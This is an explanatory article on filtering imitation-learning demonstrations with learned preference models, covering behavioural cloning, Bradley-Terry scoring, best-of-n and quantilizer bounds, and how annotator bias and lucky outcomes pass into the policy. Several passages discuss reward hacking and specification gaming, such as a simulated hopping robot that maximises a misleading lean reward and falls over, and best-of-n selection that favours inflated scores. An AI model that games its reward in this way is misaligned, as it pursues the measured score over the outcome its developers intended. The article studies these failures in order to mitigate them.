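# Filtering imitation data with a learned preference model, and what happens to annotator bias

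## What does it mean to filter demonstrations with a preference model?

Preference filtering is a way of cleaning the data that a machine learns to imitate. People first record examples of the desired behaviour, such as a remotely controlled robot arm stacking cubes or a written answer to a question. Other people then compare some of those examples in pairs and pick the better one. Engineers train a model on these choices to score any example, run it over the whole collection, and let the learning system imitate only the examples that score well. In robotics this is a form of data curation. Developers of language models use a closely related method called rejection sampling.

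A demonstration is a recorded example, and the demonstrator is the person or model that produced it. A judge is whoever compares demonstrations. The policy is the system that learns, a rule that takes a situation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. The preference model is the model that scores demonstrations, which much of the literature calls a "reward model".

### Why imitation copies mistakes

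Most imitation learning is behavioural cloning; *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) calls it the field's most prevalent method. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The dataset D holds pairs of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took there, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this loss small:

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | s) ], averaged over the pairs in D.

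The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the demonstrator did. For a language model, s is the prompt plus the text so far, and a is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. They usually mask out the prompt so that the model learns to write responses and not questions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

That formula has no term for correctness. Suppose that at one junction 70 of 100 demonstrations turn left, which is right, and 30 turn right, into a wall. If p is the policy's probability of turning left, the loss there is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. A perfectly trained policy therefore hits the wall three times in ten. Ten thousand more demonstrations from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. With continuous actions and a squared-error loss,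 the best fit is the average of left and right, which nobody demonstrated. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes the general point that cloning aims to match the demonstrator's distribution of actions, which is a different goal from earning a high reward.

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) trace the problem to standard cloning's use of the teacher's recorded actions in place of ideal ones. The engineer wants a policy close to the ideal one the teacher has in mind. Sagheb and Losey measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and derive the cloning loss, but averaged over ideal actions a\*. Those actions aren't available. The dataset instead contains a = a\* + ε, where ε is the teacher's error at that moment.

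In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used human demonstrations of mixed quality to train a real robot arm to stack cubes. Policies cloned from a random sample of the demonstrations sometimes waved the gripper around the target or dropped the cube from an unsafe height. The faults in the demonstrations also included waving and jittering.

A copied fault can also do more damage than the original. A human who overshoots will usually correct the error, but cloning covers only the situations in the demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that these do not necessarily include the situations a policy's own errors lead to. A single error can therefore leave the policy with no examples to follow.

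Discarding demonstrations leaves less data for training, but this doesn't always do much harm. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) lists as a known puzzle of behavioral cloning that a smaller dataset sometimes produces a better policy than a larger one.

### Demonstrators, judges and their errors

Demonstrators and judges are both annotators, and one person may do both jobs. A demonstrator's mistakes end up in the demonstrations being filtered, while a judge's mistakes end up in the preference model that filters them.

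Judges are used because people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert describes as a core intuition of the field. For example, someone who could never fold a T-shirt with two joysticks can still see which of two T-shirts is folded.

Some mistakes are random. In Sagheb and Losey's air-hockey task, a teacher may press the wrong joystick button. The slip doesn't depend on where the puck is, and on the next attempt the teacher will make a different slip or none. Other mistakes are systematic, meaning they recur in the same direction, as when a judge always picks the longer of two answers regardless of content.

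Collecting more judgments per comparison reduces only random error. If judges err independently on a fifth of all comparisons, a majority vote of three errs on about 10% and a vote of five on about 6%. But if all the judges favour longer text, adding more of them does not correct that bias. Replacing the people with a model does not obviously help, since Lambert reports that GPT-4, a common choice of judge, has a known length bias and a bias toward text that resembles its own.

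Demonstrators and judges can both make systematic and random errors. A demonstrator may habitually overshoot the goal, for example, and a judge may have lapses of attention. A cloned policy that samples its actions reproduces the demonstrator's random slips at about the rate they occurred, as the junction example shows. Those slips are the most natural target for a filter.

### From comparisons to a score

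The usual bridge from verdicts to scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p > 0 and assumes that a judge prefers a to b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Strengths are awkward to train because they must stay positive, so practitioners write p = e^r, where the score r can be any number. Dividing through by e^r(a) then gives

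P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

When the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either option. If a leads by 1, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 95% for a lead of 3. Under the model, judges therefore contradict themselves occasionally, mostly when the scores are close.

In practice a neural network computes r. For text, engineers typically take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then choose the network's parameters to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all compared pairs,

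loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

If the chosen item leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13. The slope of the loss follows the same pattern, so a pair hardly changes the network if the network already agrees with the judge's ranking by a wide margin, but changes it a lot if the network ranks the pair the other way. Unfortunately, this is also true when the network was right and the judge was wrong.

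The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. With language models, the two answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores of all answers to just one prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. The network's shared parameters limit how freely the scores for different prompts can shift relative to each other, but no comparison directly links them.

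In preference data, "chosen" means "better than the alternative shown". Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that in some comparisons every candidate is wrong. A high score from the preference model therefore predicts what the annotators would pick. The score reflects any tastes the annotators share as well as the quality of the answer, and filtering by it can pass those tastes on to the policy.

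### The pipeline, on one dataset

Kuhar and colleagues ran the whole procedure on a standard simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a square nut and fits it onto a peg. Six human operators supplied 50 demonstrations each, and the dataset's 300 demonstrations are divided equally into good, okay and bad. The researchers kept the labels for half of the demonstrations and hid them for the other half. In the harder version of the test, the two halves came from different operators.

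The team's judges gave each demonstration only one quality label. The team then cut the demonstrations into segments and treated a segment from a good demonstration as preferred to one from an okay demonstration. They also recorded each moment's relative position in the full demonstration, since the same movement can be sensible early on and a mistake near the end. One network compressed each segment into a short numerical summary, and a second, the critic, learned from the pairs to score each summary.

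The critic then scored the stretches of every demonstration in the hidden half, and a statistical model fitted to the labelled data assigned each stretch to a quality group. Each demonstration's rating was its share of "good" stretches. The team ranked all 150 demonstrations, kept the top 50, and trained a policy on those by behavioural cloning. Of the 50 kept, 39 came from the good group, compared with 18 under random choice.

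The filter is useful, but it lets some poor demonstrations through. It also needed labels for half the data, although the economic case for the method depends on labelling only a small part. And because it keeps or discards whole demonstrations, it loses the good parts of poor ones, as Kuhar and colleagues concede.

Scores can also come from sources other than human comparisons. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) describes filters that rate how smooth a movement is or flag statistical outliers, without a judge. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) objects to human ratings because the data people consider good does not always suit what the robot can do. It derives its ratings from the robot's own successes and failures instead.

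### Four ways to select

Once every demonstration has a score, somebody must decide what to do with it. All the common rules fit one formula, a cloning loss in which demonstration i carries a weight w(i):

L(θ) = −Σ w(i) log π_θ(a(i) | s(i)) / Σ w(i).

Plain cloning gives every demonstration a weight of 1, while a filter in the strict sense gives each one a weight of either 0 or 1. The table shows an example from Lambert with five prompts, four candidate answers to each prompt, and a score for every answer.

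| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A score cut-off keeps every answer that scores above a fixed value. A cut-off of 0.75 keeps three answers. The advantage of this rule is that it keeps few answers from a bad batch, but it depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. If a retrained model scored every answer 0.1 higher, the same cut-off would keep five answers, even though none had improved.

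Keeping the top fraction avoids this, because adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking. The top quarter here consists of the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Two of them come from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5, so the policy gets no training on prompt 5. If low scores indicate hard questions, this rule removes those questions from the training data. It also keeps a quarter of the demonstrations even when the entire batch is poor.

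Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates for each prompt. With n = 4, it also keeps five of the twenty answers, but one per prompt, including the answer to prompt 5 that scored 0.6. It compares answers only within a prompt, as did the comparisons the preference model learned from. However, it keeps the best of four answers even when all four are bad. Lambert notes that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 candidates per prompt, or more.

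The last rule keeps all the data but gives it varying weights. *TOPReward* (2026) gives each part of a robot demonstration a positive weight based on the progress a vision-language model detects in it, so parts that show less progress count for less. With 50 demonstrations for each of six real tasks, this weighting beat plain behavior cloning on the same data in every task, though each task had only ten trials.

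Weighting and filtering are less distinct in practice than in theory. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a model that estimates how far a task has advanced, and weight each short run of actions by the progress that follows it. Clear progress gets a weight of 1, and slight progress gets a weight between 0 and 1. They say the method "softly filters" the data, but actions that lose ground get a weight of exactly 0, which excludes them from training. Their policy succeeded in 83% of attempts to fold a T-shirt that started out flat, compared with 8% for plain cloning. Their progress model learned from videos in which people had marked the stages of the task, rather than from comparisons. *ARM* (2026) gets similar weights from judgements of relative progress.

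### Ranked demonstrations, and the step that filtering leaves out

Researchers scored demonstrations with models trained on rankings before they used such models as filters. An influential example is T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues built for video games and simulated walking robots in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Two years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had trained game-playing agents on human comparisons, but people had to supply thousands of them while the agent was learning. T-REX needed only a set of demonstrations ranked in advance. It drew pairs of short clips from them (5,000 pairs for each simulated robot), labelled the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, and fitted a score with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the robot tests, the ranking came from the simulator's true rewards,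 so those results provide little evidence about human judges.

Brown and colleagues then used the score for reinforcement learning, a step that filtering omits, in which the policy tries out its own behaviour and changes to score higher. Across the benchmarks, the resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. A cloned policy can't improve this way, because the score only determines which existing examples it sees. Kuhar and colleagues later adapted T-REX as a plain filter, one of the baselines for their own method, and 27 of the 50 demonstrations it selected were good.

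Searching for behaviour that scores well can also turn up behaviour that is wrong. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used one scoring model, trained partly on comparisons between robot videos, for both reinforcement learning and selecting imitation data. In reinforcement learning, it raised a robot's success on a simple task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. A rival scoring model reached only 55%, because it often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object and training then reinforced that mistake. For imitation, Liang and colleagues used their model to pick the 100 best-matching clips from a store of unlabelled recordings, then fine-tuned a policy on them. A scoring error at this stage can add a bad clip to the 100, but it cannot lead the robot to generate more bad examples for training.

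## How does filtering change the policy that imitates what is left?

The harm one bad clip does depends on what else the filter kept, because a cloned policy reproduces the proportions in its data, as the junction example showed. So the first step in predicting how a filter will affect a policy is to work out the proportions in the remaining data.

### The distribution after filtering

Let μ(a | s) be the share of demonstrations in situation s in which the demonstrator took action a, and let k(a, s) be the probability that the filter keeps such a demonstration. (For a language model, s can be a prompt and a a whole answer.) Of the original demonstrations, a share μ(a | s) k(a, s) took action a and also got through. Adding up these products over all actions gives the share that got through at all, which is the keep fraction q(s) for that situation. Among the survivors, action a therefore has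 the share

μ_kept(a | s) = μ(a | s) k(a, s) / q(s).

A policy that minimises the cloning loss on the surviving data has exactly these probabilities. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels q(s), so filtering multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of their keep rates. If the filter keeps long answers twice as often as short ones, the policy's ratio of long to short answers doubles, whether or not the judges meant to favour length.

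*Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2025) uses the formula for a filter that keeps only correct answers, where k is 1 or 0 and q(s) is the source's accuracy on that problem. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted version, with a positive reward in place of k. With a perfect filter, the source's accuracy does not affect the resulting policy. A source that is right 10% of the time leads to the same policy as one that is right 90% of the time, provided their correct answers come in the same proportions, although it needs nine times as many samples to produce the same number of correct answers.

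Real filters are not perfect, and they usually respond to more than one feature at once. Suppose the judges care about correctness but also like length:

| Kind of answer | Share before | Keep rate | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 36.6% |
| Correct and long | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 43.9% |
| Wrong and long | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 19.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.41 | 100% |

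The filter discards 59% of the data, and wrong answers fall from 20% to 19.5%. Long answers meanwhile rise from 50% to 63%. An engineer who looked only at long answers would think the filter worked well, since the wrong ones among them fall from 40% to 31%. But it also removes 70% of the short answers, all of which were correct, and that cancels nearly the whole gain. (How the keep rates for correct and faulty demonstrations determine the final error rate is the subject of the next section.)

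Filtering can do more damage if the policy always gives the most probable answer, as many deployed systems do, instead of sampling. If each row of the table were a single answer, such a policy would switch from always giving the short correct answer to always giving the long correct one. A moderate shift in the data would then completely change the policy's behaviour, though harmlessly in this case.

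All of this describes the distribution that training aims at, which the trained model may not reach. Chen, Gao and Wu took reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, dropped those that were too long or had a wrong final answer, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 690 left for training. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 23.8% to 18.4%. It picked up the style of its source (phrases such as "Let me check") without the ability. The filter had used true correctness, with no human taste involved, so being correct is not enough to make an example useful to a particular learner. The same researchers later fine-tuned the original small model on 500 samples from a version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning, and it matched the developer's own instruction-tuned version.

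### How far the policy can move

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives the size of the change. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

with natural logarithms. Suppose the filter keeps exactly those demonstrations whose scores put them in the top fraction q. Every survivor becomes 1/q times as probable as before, so the logarithm equals log(1/q) for all of them, and so does the average. Keeping half the data moves the distribution by 0.69, keeping a tenth by 2.30, and keeping a hundredth by 4.61.

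If the filter keeps answers partly by chance, the ratio is k/q, which is at most 1/q, so log(1/q) becomes an upper limit on the divergence. In the three-answer example, the keep fraction is 0.41 and the limit is 0.89, but the shift between the three kinds of answer comes to only about 0.05. A filter that discards most of a dataset has therefore not necessarily selected for anything.

Best-of-n has a lower limit than a top-fraction filter of the same strictness. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n random answers has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n−1 must all fall below it. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the total comes to

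log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this is 0.64, compared with 1.39 for keeping the top quarter. The difference arises because the best of four random draws sometimes falls outside the top quarter.

This expression is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), although many papers quote it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of n is the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The divergence from the original 50/50 policy therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the expression passes 5.9 at n = 1,000. The expression is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws, which is usually the case for long text but not for yes-or-no answers. *Information Theoretic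 Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to outputs that vary continuously.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single draw at most n/(n+1) of the time, as judged by the score used for selection. Going from 10 candidates to 30 raises that upper bound from 91% to 97%, while the upper bound on the divergence rises from 1.40 to 2.43. The additional candidates therefore bring little improvement relative to how far they move the policy.

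A small divergence suggests that the policy has kept most of its other abilities, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. In the example, the divergence of 0.05 came almost entirely from a change in length.

### A limit on rare harms

The ratio 1/q leads to a more useful guarantee, which Jessica Taylor worked out while looking for an alternative to agents that pursue a goal as hard as possible. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) applied this to demonstrations by ranking them with an imperfect reward and cloning the top fraction. This procedure is the same as preference filtering, except that the scores come from that reward instead of a preference model.

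Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage an action does. No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was, so

E_kept[c] = Σ μ_kept(a) c(a) ≤ Σ ( μ(a) / q ) c(a) = E_μ[c] / q.

If filtering keeps a fraction q of the data, the expected cost afterward is at most 1/q times the expected cost before. For Taylor's case, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that selecting from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and selecting from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

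If one of 1,000 demonstrations contains a dangerous fault and the filter keeps the top 100, the worst case is that the preference model ranks the faulty demonstration first. The fault rate then rises from 0.1% to 1%. Keeping a fraction q of the demonstrations can multiply the rate by at most 1/q, which is ten here, even if the preference model learned from malicious judges. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the n draws.

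Keeping the top-scoring fraction q of actions is the best rule if no expected cost may grow by more than a factor of 1/q, whatever the cost function. One possible cost function is zero for every action except one, so this requirement limits each action's probability to 1/q times its original value. The policy with the highest expected score under that requirement raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to the limit and drops the rest.

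However, the guarantee helps only with faults that are rare to begin with. If 20% of demonstrations are faulty and q is 10%, the limit is 200%, which rules out nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that adjusting the keep fraction seems to improve performance while risk builds up, until a possibly sudden failure. In the example above, keeping one demonstration in 1,000 could leave only the dangerous one.

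How much more common a harm can become also depends on what the filter treats as one item. If it keeps an eighth of whole demonstrations, any harm can become at most 8 times as common. If it instead judges first and second halves separately and keeps an eighth of each, a policy that chains them together can make a harm that needs a particular pair of halves 64 times as common. Longer chains can increase this further. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

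The bound applies only to costs that are never negative. Carey splits true performance into the reward the engineer wrote down and an unstated remainder. If the remainder can do only limited good, keeping the top fraction gives the best guarantee. If it can be very good, the filter might discard the demonstrations that have the unmeasured benefit, and in the worst case plain imitation or plain optimisation does better. For example, a robot operator who pauses to check that nobody is standing near the arm may look slow to a judge. The bound limits how much more often the robot does harm that the operators already did occasionally, but not how many of those pauses disappear.

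Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In the hopping task, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the intended goal was to stay upright and travel. The reinforcement learner maximised the lean and fell over. Policies cloned from the top-ranked demonstrations met the intended goal better than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks, but they compared much less favourably with plain cloning. Keeping the top 1% of demonstrations helped substantially in the hopping task, while keeping larger fractions made little difference. In the other two tasks, filtering did somewhat worse than plain cloning. One of these was video pinball, the only task to which the guarantee strictly applied.

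Part of the gap between theory and practice arises because the inequality describes the filtered distribution, which a trained policy only approximates. An action that no demonstrator took has μ(a) = 0, so the bound allows it no probability. A network will usually give it some, and the bound does not limit the harm that the action can then do.

### What the training objective maximises

Filtering followed by cloning is closely related to reinforcement learning, although the two look quite different. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) makes this connection, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a full derivation.

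Let R(a) be 1 if the filter keeps answer a and 0 if it does not. The aim of reinforcement learning would be to maximise J(θ), the probability that the policy's own answer gets through. The data came from μ and not from the policy, so rewrite J as an average over the data:

J(θ) = E_π[ R(a) ] = E_μ[ ( π_θ(a) / μ(a) ) R(a) ].

This requires that the data could contain any answer the policy might give. Now use the fact that u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π_θ(a)/μ(a) gives

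J(θ) ≥ E_μ[ R(a) (1 + log π_θ(a) − log μ(a)) ].

Only the middle term depends on the policy. It equals q times the average of log π_θ over the kept answers, which is the cloning objective on filtered data. Making the kept answers more probable therefore raises a lower bound on the policy's chance of passing the filter.

Zhu and colleagues state the result without the constant terms. The logarithm of a probability is never positive and J is never negative, so this version of the inequality holds for any policy and is almost uninformative. The constants make the lower bound equal J when the policy equals μ.

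The floor can be much looser elsewhere. Suppose one answer to a prompt passes the filter, it makes up a share p of the data, and after training the policy always gives it. The policy now passes every time, so J = 1, but the floor is p(1 + log(1/p)), which is 0.85 for p = 0.5, 0.33 for p = 0.1, and 0.06 for p = 0.01. The smaller p is, the further the policy has moved from the data, and the further the floor falls below the policy's actual success rate.

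*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradients of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning averages the gradient of log π over the demonstrators' answers, while reinforcement learning averages it over the policy's own answers, each multiplied by its reward. If the policy wrote the candidates and the filter's decision is the reward, the two gradients point in the same direction at the first update. They then diverge because the policy has changed and the data have not. Sampling new answers from the current policy realigns them, which is one reason to filter in repeated rounds.

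A tighter lower bound does not guarantee a better policy. *On the Generalization of SFT* weights each example by the probability the policy currently gives it, and Zhu and colleagues prove that this tightens the bound. They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples in each of two fields. In mathematics, the weighting raised average accuracy to 28%, from 17% with ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions, it gave 29%, worse than both ordinary fine-tuning (33%) and no fine-tuning (31%). The policy had concentrated on examples to which it already gave high probability and drifted away from its starting point. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised medical accuracy to 42%.

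In every version of this proof, the reward is whether an answer passes the filter. In the three-answer example, 41% of the original answers passed, and 45% of the answers from the policy trained on those would pass. So the policy improved by the theorem's measure, while its accuracy rose from 80% to 80.5%.

### What disappears from the data

Since the filter multiplies existing probabilities, anything with probability zero stays at zero. If no operator ever approached the cube from the left, no keep rate will produce a policy that does, unless the network happens to generalise that way. A filtered policy can still do much better than the average demonstrator if it copies the good attempts and leaves out the slips. It can also combine steps that no single person combined, but each step has to come from some demonstration. Le Roux and colleagues note that training only on positive examples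 keeps the policy close to the source of the data, which limits progress until someone collects new samples.

Filtering also shrinks the sample. Keeping a tenth of the data makes the random error in any estimated proportion about three times (√10) as large. This hardly matters for common situations, but the filter may leave one example or none of those that came up only a handful of times.

The filter also changes how often the policy sees each situation. A situation that made up a share P(s) of the data before filtering makes up P(s) q(s)/q afterwards, where q(s) is the fraction of its demonstrations that the filter keeps and q is the fraction kept overall. Hard situations have fewer good demonstrations, so their share shrinks. Suppose a model answers an easy problem correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, with ten attempts at each. A perfect correctness filter will keep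 about nine answers to the easy problem and has just under a 10% chance of keeping any answer to the hard one. The examples that would have taught the policy most are nearly all missing, and as Le Roux and colleagues point out, the computation spent on the failed attempts is wasted. Best-of-n keeps one answer per prompt, so it doesn't underrepresent hard prompts in this way.

In robotics, recoveries are the most awkward demonstrations to lose. When an operator fumbles a grasp, backs off and tries again, the demonstration contains a visible mistake, and a judge will reasonably prefer a clean one. But that demonstration may also be the only record of what to do after a fumble. Suppose operators fumble in 20 of 100 demonstrations and recover in 15 of those. A policy that copied all 100 perfectly would succeed 95% of the time. If filtering removes all 20, the policy will still fumble occasionally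 because its network is imperfect, but it will have no example of how to recover. If it then fails after every fumble, it must fumble in no more than 5% of attempts to match the unfiltered policy. Whether it can is an empirical question, and the answer will depend on the task.

Scoring short stretches of a demonstration, as SARM does, lets the filter discard the fumble and keep the recovery. However, it also gives the weaker guarantee on rare harms described above, because the policy chains together pieces that the filter accepted one at a time.

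### Selection for luck

So far we have assumed that the keep rate depends on what the demonstrator did, but it often depends on the outcome. The filter can then favour bad decisions that happened to end well.

Suppose a gamble pays 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always pays 20. The gamble is worth 10 on average, so the safe action is twice as good. Of 1,000 demonstrators, half gamble and half play safe. About 50 gambles win. An engineer ranks all the demonstrations by payoff and clones the top ones:

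| Keep fraction | Gambles kept | Safe actions kept | Average payoff in kept data | Average payoff of the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 500 | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 28 | 19 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 60 | 15 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Mild filtering improves the policy because it removes the losing gambles. At a keep fraction of 10% the gain is gone, and at 5% the policy gambles every time and earns less than it would without a filter. The average payoff in the kept data still rises steadily to 100 as the filter gets stricter, so judging the filter by the quality of the demonstrations it keeps would mean choosing the worst setting in the table.

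The formula for the filtered distribution still holds, with k as the chance that an action's outcome passes the filter. At the strictest setting, that chance is 10% for the gamble and zero for the safe action. The lower bound also holds. A policy that always gambles maximises the probability of a payoff of 100, which is what the engineer asked for by keeping only those outcomes. Weighting each demonstration by its payoff instead of using a cut-off would at least favour the better action. The policy would then gamble a third of the time and earn about 16.7 on average.

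Lucky wins are also a rare event of the kind the quantilizer bound describes. They make up 5% of the original data, so a filter that keeps 5% of the data can make them up to 20 times as common, at which point they are all of the kept data. With a stricter filter, fewer lucky wins are enough to fill the kept set. The same thing can happen with language models when a filter checks only the final answer. A random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and the filter keeps those correct guesses along with the real solutions.

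The same problem arises in return-conditioned imitation, a related method in which the policy trains on every demonstration with the eventual outcome as an extra input, and the engineer asks for a high outcome at deployment. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is proportional to μ(a | s) times the probability of a high outcome given a, which is the filtered distribution again. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that such policies fail in random environments for this reason. Its remedy is to group demonstrations by features that the environment's randomness does not determine, and to replace each demonstration's outcome with its group's average.

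Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022), proved that the method comes close to the best policy if the environment is nearly deterministic and the target outcome is common enough in the data. Their bound on the error grows with the amount of randomness divided by the share of demonstrations that reach the target, so even a little randomness matters when the target is rare. A filter can guard against this by scoring a decision on what usually follows from it, since a judge who watches a single recording sees only what followed that time.

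## When does an imperfect filter remove errors?

A filter is more accurate when it scores a decision by what usually follows from it, but no preference model ranks every demonstration correctly. The filter's effect on the policy's errors depends on the probability φ that it keeps a correct demonstration and the probability ψ that it keeps a faulty one.

### The share of errors that remains

Let p be the share of faulty demonstrations before filtering. Of the original data, a share pψ is faulty and survives, while a share (1 − p)φ is correct and survives. The faulty share of the filtered data is therefore

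p_after = pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)φ).

Suppose 30% of demonstrations are faulty, and the filter keeps 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 demonstrations, 56 correct and 9 faulty ones remain, so the error share falls to 9/65, or about 14%. Suppose instead that the judges like something about the fault, so the filter keeps 40% of the correct demonstrations and 80% of the faulty ones. Then 28 correct and 24 faulty ones remain, and the error share rises to 24/52, or about 46%.

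Dividing the faulty survivors by the correct ones gives a simpler version of the formula:

p_after / (1 − p_after) = [ p / (1 − p) ] × (ψ / φ).

The error share falls exactly when φ exceeds ψ. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a filter with φ = 0.08 and ψ = 0.03 also leaves 14% errors, but with a tenth as much data. The filter in the earlier table of short and long answers barely lowered the error share because it kept about 41% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

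Reaching a low error share takes a very selective filter. Reducing the share from 30% to 5% requires φ to be about 8 times ψ. Reducing it to 1% requires φ to be about 42 times ψ. Since φ cannot exceed 1, the filter can then keep at most 2.4% of the faulty demonstrations.

Rejecting correct demonstrations does less damage, at least to the error share. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) examines a filter that runs generated programs against automatically written tests. Of the programs that failed these tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programming experts. Such a filter still lowers the error share whenever faults are more common among the rejected examples than among the kept ones. But relying strictly on the automatic tests shifted the training data toward simpler problems, which the error share doesn't measure.

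The same scores can give a good or a bad filter depending on how the engineer uses them. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) describes selecting preference pairs for a model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark, the preferred answer was correct in 52% of all pairs. Keeping the 40% of pairs whose preferred answer looked most likely to be correct raised this to 87%. Keeping the same number of pairs by the size of the gap between the two answers' scores lowered it to 47%, perhaps because a wide gap may only mean that the other answer was very bad. These figures imply that the better rule kept 67% of the correct pairs and 11% of the incorrect ones (φ = 0.67, ψ = 0.11), while the worse rule kept 36% and 44% (φ = 0.36, ψ = 0.44).

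### Why a stricter filter can let in more errors

Raising a cut-off lowers both φ and ψ, but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose the scores of correct demonstrations follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those of faulty demonstrations have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Most faulty demonstrations then score worse than most correct ones, but a few have something that the preference model rates very highly. If 30% of the demonstrations are faulty, the results are:

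| Cut-off | φ | ψ | Data kept | Faulty share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 74% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 44% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 16% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 4% | 56% |

A cut-off of 2 discards 84% of the data and leaves the same share of errors as in the unfiltered data. At a cut-off of 3, most of the remaining data is faulty, even though the average score rises with each increase in the cut-off.

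The same thing happens with best-of-n, where drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has a badly inflated score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction in which the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the item. They find four possible patterns in average true quality as n grows: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their method for finding the best n requires examples with both a score and a measurement of true quality, so an engineer can't locate the turning point from the scores alone.

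### When a majority of correct examples is enough

A cloned policy that samples its actions will reproduce the 14% of errors left in the filtered data. A policy that always picks the most probable action may avoid the error entirely, because correct examples only need to outnumber faulty ones.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a version of this for a simple classification problem. The points come from two equally common groups, and a generator labels each point's group, with probability p of being wrong. A filter then keeps correctly labelled points with probability φ and wrongly labelled ones with probability ψ. A linear classifier, which separates the groups with one flat boundary, trains on the points that remain.

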